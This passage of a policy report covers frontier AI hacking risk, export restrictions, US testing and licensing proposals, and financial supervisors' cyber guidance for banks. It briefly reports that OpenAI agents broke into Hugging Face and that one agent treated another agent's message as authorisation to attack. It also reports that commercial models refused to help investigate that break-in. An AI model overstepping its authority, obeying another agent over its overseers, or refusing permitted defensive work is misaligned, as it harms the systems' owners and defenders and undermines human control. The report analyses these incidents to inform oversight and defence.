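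Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that, before the withdrawal, companies' plans for failures hadn't covered a shutdown that the law requires and the supplier can't fix. Customers usually had no remedy under their contracts. Some businesses had built the models into their daily work, and that work stopped partway through.

### National models, guaranteed access and shared testing

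The most obvious protection is for a country to build its own frontier model. No foreign government could switch it off, and the country could adapt it to its own banks and power stations. But keeping up would be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country would need between 8 and 43 times its original budget after three years. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running such models.

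Several countries could share the cost of building their own model, but they would still have to match companies that can each raise tens of billions of dollars. Running another developer's open-weight model on their own computers is cheaper. Hugging Face did this when commercial models refused to help it investigate July's break-in. The developer can't withdraw a copy that a country has already downloaded. However, most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing the next generation.

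Allies could instead ask Washington to guarantee their access, which would give them the best models without the expense of building their own. But they would then depend on the US government to keep its promise. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite the alliance.

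A more modest promise, to give allies 30 days' notice of any restriction, might be easier to keep. A bank could then move its work to another model, though it would still lose the better tool.

Shared testing gives allies information about a model even if it doesn't give them access to it. The British and American institutes can check each other's results, and a government that has tested a model itself doesn't have to rely on claims by its maker or the US government. Both countries reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, but British users still lost access to it.

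Shared testing also requires the US government's consent, or at least its tolerance. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the government's unpublished rules prevent companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

Of these options, shared testing and a tested open-weight model to fall back on look the most practical for a medium-sized country. It could have both within months, while building a competitive national model would take years and might never succeed.

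### How long a restriction can work

A restriction on a closed model stops being useful once anyone can download an equally good one. AISI estimated how long that takes by counting the months between the releases of closed models and open-weight models that scored about the same. In July 2026 it put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

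The best open-weight model in the comparison was GLM-5.2, released in June. It did about as well on AISI's short puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February, and about as well on the simulated networks as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, in November 2025.

The range fits the best open-weight model better than the others. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the puzzles. On the simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best closed model of its time, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was longer than seven months.

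AISI gives other reasons for caution. It trusts the results from its simulated networks less than the puzzle scores because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than its tests showed. Most importantly, GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before the jump in April. AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

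Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced on 16 July, gave an early indication. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment a week later, before Moonshot had released the model's parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company network, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Simulated company network, complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
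| ExploitBench, flaws where the model ran its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 did about as well on the network as Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16 steps in AISI's tests. That suggests a lag of about five months, within AISI's range. Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. Allowing for the small sample, its true success rate at running its own code on ExploitBench was probably below 9%, while the best closed models succeeded on about half the flaws. An open-weight model could now occasionally break into a weakly defended network, but it didn't yet have the exploit-writing ability that had made Mythos Preview alarming.

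The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get such results from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is uncertain.

By December, about five months had passed since AISI's estimate, roughly as long as the estimated lag. Both closed and open-weight models have improved since then, so the lag may have grown or shrunk.

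If the gap is still 4 to 7 months, defenders have that long to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, which leaves one to four months to find the flaws and write the fixes. A restriction that also keeps the model from defenders wastes some of that time. The 18-day restriction in June took up about a seventh of a four-month gap.

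Restricting the best models also does little to stop attackers who don't need them. The person who broke into South Korea's banks relied mainly on a DeepSeek model that anyone could download. Export controls can delay criminals' access to the most dangerous abilities by some months, which is worthwhile if defenders have the model in the meantime, but they can't prevent that access permanently.

### Washington's voluntary system

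Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that took almost the opposite approach and set up a voluntary system. The head of the NSA decides, with the help of classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. By its own terms, this part of the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

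The government finished the details of its voluntary tests for AI models' hacking ability in early August, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but had not published them by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner was still asking which models the tests covered, and called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

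The best argument for this system is speed. Officials can change their tests as soon as a new model makes the old ones too easy, and Congress couldn't rewrite a law that often. Officials can also use secret intelligence about what foreign hackers are trying to do.

The best argument against secret testing is that outsiders can't tell whether it is fair, or even voluntary. A developer that has watched the government switch off a competitor's product will hesitate to refuse a request. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to take the safety of AI on institutional faith, but it has to if the tests are secret.

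In late September the government added a second executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord isn't binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

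The accord now has deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Outside auditors are better than relying on a company's own judgement, but an auditor whom the company hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient. The accord also gives nobody the power to act on a bad report.

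### The Gold Eagle clearing house

The June executive order also created a clearing house for software flaws called Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) launched in July. It sits in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies and open-source projects can take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle coordinates who scans which software, checks the flaws found, and decides which ones need fixing first. It is also meant to reduce duplicate scans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

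If ten banks use the same open-source library and each has an AI model search it, they may pay ten times to find the same flaw, and the volunteers who maintain the library may receive ten reports. With a clearing house, one search could serve all ten banks and produce one checked report. Firms also search too little for flaws when others get most of the benefit, and a shared search would help with that.

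The main objection to Gold Eagle is that it addresses the easier part of the problem. Suppose a project receives 18 reports a week, six of them duplicates. Each report takes an hour to check, and half of the other 12 need a four-hour fix. Removing the duplicates cuts the work only from 42 hours to 36, because fixes take up most of the time. Unless the clearing house also pays people to write patches, it will shorten the queue only a little.

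A central collection of unfixed flaws would also be an attractive target for spies. The order gives the NSA a part in forming the clearing house, but the agency breaks into foreign computers and could use such flaws to do so. Foreign software makers may therefore be reluctant to take part.

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports of flaws, but gave no figures. Gold Eagle's usefulness will depend on how many of those flaws are fixed.

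### Britain, the European Union and China

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, but a British law could make the test compulsory. The best argument for such a law is that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's test, even after years of cooperation. A law would also give Andrew Bailey some of the testing he has been asking for.

The argument against the test is that Britain has little leverage. A developer that dislikes it could delay its British release, and British firms would go without a useful tool that attackers elsewhere would still have. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but AISI still depends on the companies' cooperation.

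The European Union's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models from any country once they are on the EU market or people in the EU use their output. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", a category that depends on a model's capabilities, must also test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The term is broader here than in finance and covers large-scale harm of any kind. The ESRB thinks the Act could address some of its concerns.

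The Act's duties are public and apply to every developer with a model above the threshold, but a company can avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe. An EU law also can't make a company sell to European banks, so the Act doesn't address the loss of access in June. The duties are in force, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026.

Unlike any of these measures, an agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all the leading developers, because the two countries control them. They could agree to test models for hacking ability before anyone releases the parameters. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. China has its own reason to agree, because criminals can use Chinese models against Chinese banks.

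The obstacle to an agreement is that neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping a stronger model for itself. The two governments also use hacking to spy on each other. A narrow agreement on public releases would be easier to check than a limit on secret research. By early December 2026, they had published no joint rules on releasing models.

### Licensing and the new Congress

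Anthropic objected to the June order but not to governments having the power to block dangerous models. Two days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Anthropic's support is partly self-interested, because large companies can afford compulsory tests more easily than small competitors can.

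Opponents of licensing saw the June export order as a warning. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use on any AI company whenever someone finds a flaw. The blog Out of Control, which had already argued against formal licences, suggests in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* that the order may lead to something far worse.

That criticism partly supports the other side, because the government switched off two models without any licensing law. Refusing to pass one doesn't remove that power. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Such a law would restrain officials as well as companies, but only if courts could enforce it quickly, since a year-long appeal wouldn't help a company whose model is out of date in six months.

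Congress did little about AI in 2026. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. The most ambitious plan at the time was a Senate draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

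The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and began preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced models (EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026)). By early December there were three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026)).

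| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for harm that models do to others without instructions |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No advanced model could come out without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

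The SAFE AI Act is the only one that would clearly have applied to a case like OpenAI's in July, because it would require testing before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a test just before release would have come too late. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that regulation in general pays too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how companies run and contain their models.

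Its main drawback is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it will have grown about 14-fold by then. None of the three bills could stop a Chinese company from releasing an open-weight model.

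All three bills will have to be reintroduced in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and the Democrats' new majority is smaller than that, so they will need some Republican votes. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. So far the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the other two bills have none. Public opinion may help. In a poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, although that doesn't show which kind they would support.

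Compulsory testing seems more likely to be adopted than full licensing, because the big developers have already accepted outside auditors and early government access. Trump might still sign something stronger. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what his administration already does.

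## What financial supervisors ask of banks

Laws on AI developers may take years, but financial supervisors can already license banks, inspect them and order them to fix weaknesses. Since April 2026, supervisors in many countries have told banks to prepare for attackers with better AI. They have written few new AI rules and want banks to do what existing rules require much faster.

### Britain's advice from May to November

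In May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They judged that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix more flaws and fix them faster, track outside software in their networks, and be able to recover quickly. They also asked firms to consider the danger from old systems that no longer get patches. They added in a closing note that none of this was a new expectation.

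The FCA then reviewed how a group of firms was coping. According to the law firm Linklaters, the firms got the most from frontier models when they combined them with specialist tools, careful checking and experienced staff. Without these, the models produced long lists of theoretical flaws that were hard to confirm or rank. The firms also found real flaws faster than staff could test and install patches. Open-source projects have had the same problem, which makes the firms' account plausible.

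The firms also found that a model can combine several flaws rated low in severity into one serious attack. A bank that fixes only the flaws rated "critical" may therefore still be vulnerable.

On 19 November the regulators published "effective practices" on AI. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that these aren't binding. The regulators also opened a consultation on cyber risk, which runs until 26 February 2027 and adds no rules either. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, said, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules."

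Regulators can't punish a bank just for ignoring non-binding advice. But the advice shows what supervisors are likely to ask about, and a bank that ignored it and then suffered a breach would struggle to argue that it had met the binding rules.

Firms seem to take the subject seriously. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected the hacking ability of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Asked where management attention had grown most, 64% named finding and patching flaws. (Attention is easier to report than faster patching, so this doesn't show that firms have become safer.)

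The FCA received 52% more reports of cyber incidents in October 2026 than in May 2025, which had the most of any of the previous 18 months. The total doesn't show how many incidents involved AI, and firms may be reporting more because they are worried. On 26 November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, wrote in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that cyber and operational risks were becoming "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It cited more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models and recent incidents in which developers had failed to control their agents.

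### The 2027 stress test and the December exercise

An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank has enough capital to survive a recession. The Bank of England also tests what would happen if important computer systems failed. According to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, these tests are voluntary and exploratory, and the Bank invites the firms that matter most to the financial system to take part in rotation. In the 2024 test, firms worked out how an invented disruption would affect them, gave the Bank data and discussed their responses in workshops.

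The 2027 test will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Earlier tests suggest what it may reveal. The 2022 test simulated corrupted data in a system for everyday payments. It showed that banks need both a backup way to send payments and ways to reduce the harm while payments are unreliable, such as giving customers credit.

One lesson of the 2024 test was that firms can cause harm by disconnecting from a hacked bank. Each firm may sensibly cut its links to protect itself, but if they all do so at once, they may stop payments that the attacker never touched. Twenty banks have 190 possible links between pairs. If ten banks look suspicious and everyone cuts them off, only 45 links remain. Firms therefore need to plan which connections they could safely keep open, especially if AI lets attackers hit many banks together.

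The 2026 test began in April and covers the failure of a cloud provider. The Bank will publish the lessons in summer 2027. On a similar timetable, it would publish the lessons of the AI test in 2028. That is slow for a threat that changes within months, although the firms taking part will learn from the test sooner.

In the exercise planned for December 2026, the authorities themselves will practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. If three banks and a payment processor asked for help on the same night, for example, officials would have to agree on who gets the specialists first, whether to extend the settlement day and what to tell the public. The exercise could reveal, before a real incident, any decisions that two authorities each expect the other to make.

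The Bank is also updating CBEST, a scheme in which testers imitate real attacks on a firm. CBEST can find weaknesses the firm did not know about, whereas a stress test depends on the firm's own estimates.

### How other countries compare

Crisanto and colleagues reviewed what financial authorities around the world had published about frontier AI by September 2026. They found that the authorities were converging on applying existing rules with more urgency. The review does not show what banks have done, and it leaves out New Zealand, whose measures appear in News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026).

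| Place | What supervisors did | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area | Wrote to banks' chief executives | Banks should use existing AI tools to look for even minor flaws |
| United States | Federal Reserve called for regular contact with banks of all sizes | Banks keep flexibility in how they adopt AI |
| New York | Issued guidance for periods of heightened threat | The release of a more dangerous model can count as such a period |
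| Canada | Published two bulletins on AI risk | Boards should learn how faster attacks affect each line of defence |
| Australia | Sent letters, held roundtables and published a checklist for boards | Losing access to foreign AI counts as a risk |
| Hong Kong | Issued a circular and set up a task force | Banks should assume attacks at machine speed |
| New Zealand | Set out expectations for AI-related cyber risk | A general resilience standard takes effect in 2028 |

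Supervisors' statements are worded similarly but differ in legal force. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has bound financial firms since January 2025, while the Federal Reserve's statements on frontier AI came in a speech and in testimony to Congress. New Zealand's forthcoming standard will be compulsory, but it isn't specific to AI. A country can therefore demand a lot from its banks without writing a rule about AI.

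The main argument for relying on existing rules is that most attacks still exploit ordinary weaknesses. For example, standard precautions could have closed many of the gaps in the Mexican government's systems. A rule written around one model would also soon be out of date. However, Crisanto and colleagues want some additions to the rules for AI agents that banks use themselves, including a list of the agents, logs of what they do and a reliable way to stop them.

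### What each measure is meant to prevent

Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, reports that the British guidance says boards should be responsible for cyber risk. This is mainly to prevent delay, because security teams usually can't make the expensive decisions. Suppose a bank learns on a Saturday of a serious flaw in its online banking service, and the patch requires a two-hour shutdown. If only a committee that meets on Tuesday can approve the shutdown, attackers have three days to exploit the flaw. A board can decide in advance who may order a shutdown at any hour. It can also pay to replace software that nobody patches any more.

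Faster patching is meant to keep attackers from getting in through known flaws. British regulators want firms to replace periodic checks with continuous "exposure management". If a bank scans its systems once a month, a new flaw goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, compared with about 12 hours if it scans daily. The regulators suggest starting with systems that can be reached from outside, then moving on to internal ones. They also want firms to look for insecure settings as well as faulty code.

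CMORG, a British group of officials and financial firms, expects the time allowed for fixing security flaws to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. Most organisations are far from working that fast. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws CISA considers critical, down from 38% a year earlier.

Some attackers will still get in, so Adrian and colleagues also recommend segmentation. Suppose a bank has 2,000 machines on one open network. An intruder on any of them can try to reach the other 1,999. If the bank divides them into 40 groups of 50, the intruder can directly reach only 49 others and has to get past a guarded connection to reach the next group. Under a stricter approach called zero trust, systems check every request, even one from inside the network. Both measures make it harder to steal data or spread ransomware,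 but they are expensive, and a badly set rule can block a genuine payment.

Checks on suppliers are meant to prevent one supplier's failure from disrupting the banks that rely on it. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". A bank that maps its suppliers, and their suppliers, may discover that its main service and its backup both depend on the same data centre. Crisanto and colleagues also recommend testing with important suppliers, writing a right to information into contracts, and having a credible plan to leave a supplier. Even with such plans, if fifty banks leave the same cloud provider on the same day, other providers may not have enough capacity for them all.

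Banks recover faster from the outages they fail to prevent when they have tested their recovery plans. New Zealand's standard will require banks to identify their critical operations and set limits on how much disruption they can tolerate. A test can show that a limit is unrealistic. Suppose a bank sets a four-hour limit for restoring a service, but has to copy back 200 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The copying alone would take about 44 hours.

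Information sharing is meant to stop an attacker from using the same method on the next bank. A useful warning contains something other banks can search for, such as the address of the attacker's server. Since July, the Bank of England has run a forum where firms with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore have set up similar groups. The British forum also publishes technical advice. One article, the Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, covers the software that lets defenders use a model in a controlled way.

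Human approval is meant to stop a bank's own AI from causing damage. An agent that detects strange traffic from a payment server might disconnect the server. That would be right if an intruder controlled it, but very harmful if the traffic came from a routine update. British regulators want oversight that is "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes five minutes to check, one reviewer would need almost 17 hours a day and would probably start approving requests without reading them. It makes more sense to let the agent isolate a laptop on its own but require approval before it acts on the payment server.

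A bank also has to make sure that an agent can't bypass approval. In July, one of OpenAI's agents treated another agent's message as authorisation to attack, so a bank should enforce the approval requirement through the agent's permissions, not just its instructions.

### Urgent patches and slow approvals

Hurried patches can cause outages. The May statement told firms to patch faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", but left them to decide how to balance speed against those risks. In the FCA's review, firms said their process for approving changes was one of the areas under pressure.

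Crisanto and colleagues cite a proposal from the Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms. The institute wants banks to patch outside their normal maintenance hours and everyone else to accept more planned downtime as a sign of responsible security. This argument benefits banks, but it is a good one. Customers and supervisors notice a two-hour shutdown immediately, but nobody outside the bank sees an unpatched server. If supervisors criticise only the shutdown, banks have a reason to leave the server unpatched.

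British regulators also encourage hot patching, which installs a fix automatically without interrupting the service, but the fix itself may still be faulty. A reasonable compromise is to shorten testing only for exposed systems with serious flaws, and only if the bank can quickly undo the patch.

### Small banks and poorer countries

Supervisors usually scale their demands to a firm's size and complexity, which is fair, but attackers don't scale their methods in the same way. Keeping one person watching for intruders around the clock, 168 hours a week, takes more than four full-time staff even before holidays. That is almost a tenth of the workforce at a bank with 50 employees, but a negligible expense for a bank with 50,000.

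Small banks therefore buy security from outside companies, and New Zealand's central bank warns that small banks may be particularly reliant on these suppliers. If many small banks hire the same company, its failure could affect all of them. In addition, the British forum is for firms that already have access to advanced models, so it probably leaves out many of the firms that most need help. The forum partly makes up for this by publishing its advice.

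Adrian and colleagues see a similar gap between countries. Banks in poorer countries use much of the same software as banks in rich ones, but often have fewer security staff, weaker supervision and less access to the best defensive models. They also rely more on small companies for custom-built financial software, which takes longer to patch. Custom software may be somewhat harder for AI to attack, but that helps little if a known flaw stays unpatched for months.

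Since computing power is scarce in these countries, Adrian and colleagues suggest using frontier models first on the programs that support payment and settlement systems. Until the flaws are fixed, banks can watch transactions more closely, which may catch a theft even if the intruder is already inside.

### Software that no bank can fix

A bank can't fix a flaw in Windows until Microsoft releases a patch, however strictly a supervisor enforces its patching rules. In *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, Clancy (2026) reports a call for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and act on poor patching by big technology companies.

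This seems to be the weakest part of the supervisors' approach. They can make a bank question its suppliers, but a small bank has little influence over a company with millions of customers. Adrian and colleagues want authorities to assess the resilience of the most important suppliers directly, where the law allows. One authority could then do a check that hundreds of banks would otherwise each attempt with less information. Volunteer-run open-source projects need help fixing their software more than inspections.

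### Why banks spend too little on security

A bank has good reason to invest in security, since it can lose money and customers in an attack. But others bear some of the losses. Adrian and colleagues argue that private incentives are therefore too weak to produce the security society needs, and that governments have to intervene.

Suppose an improvement costs a bank £6 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious outage from 5% to 3%. An outage would cost the bank £200 million and its customers and other firms another £400 million. The improvement saves the bank 2% of £200 million, or £4 million a year on average, so the bank doesn't buy it. It saves society as a whole 2% of £600 million, or £12 million a year, which is twice what it costs. A rule requiring the improvement would leave the bank £2 million a year worse off and everyone else £8 million better off.

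The joint statement asks firms to consider whether they have appropriate insurance, but a policy that pays the bank doesn't restore its payment service or compensate other firms for their losses.

Supervisors can also demand too much. If the outage would cost outsiders only £50 million, the same improvement would bring a total benefit of £5 million a year, less than its cost. Nobody can measure these losses precisely in advance, but the example supports stricter rules for firms whose failure would hurt many others and lighter ones for most small banks. However, small banks that share a supplier can together do as much harm as one large bank, so supervisors need to look at the supplier as well as each bank's size.

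### The IMF's seven proposals

Adrian and colleagues recommend that national authorities:

- include AI-enabled attacks on shared technology in their monitoring of financial stability
- oversee the cloud and AI companies on which many firms depend
- coordinate with energy, telecoms and other critical sectors
- run exercises that cover cash shortages and market losses as well as broken computers
- make firms report serious incidents promptly and in a standard form
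- work with other countries on testing AI models and on common safeguards
- give supervisors enough money and skilled staff, and check that firms do the same

Supervisors have already begun work on several of these proposals. The British exercise in December deals with simultaneous incidents, and the planned stress test will examine the effects on financial stability. The second proposal would do the most to address shared software. The sixth would depend mostly on governments, because a bank supervisor can't decide how an AI company tests its models.

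Standard incident reports may be the cheapest of the seven requests and among the most useful. If three banks are broken into through the same software flaw but report a "login problem", a "supplier issue" and "unusual traffic", a supervisor may treat the incidents as unrelated. A standard report that requires each bank to name the affected software lets the supervisor spot the common flaw and warn other banks before they are attacked.

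The fourth proposal is harder to carry out well. New Zealand and Australia recently tested New Zealand's four largest banks against a cyber event combined with an oil price shock, a 6% fall in GDP and a sharp fall in property prices. The banks had enough capital to withstand the downturn and keep lending, but capital doesn't repair corrupted records. A fuller test would also measure how long the banks take to rebuild their records.
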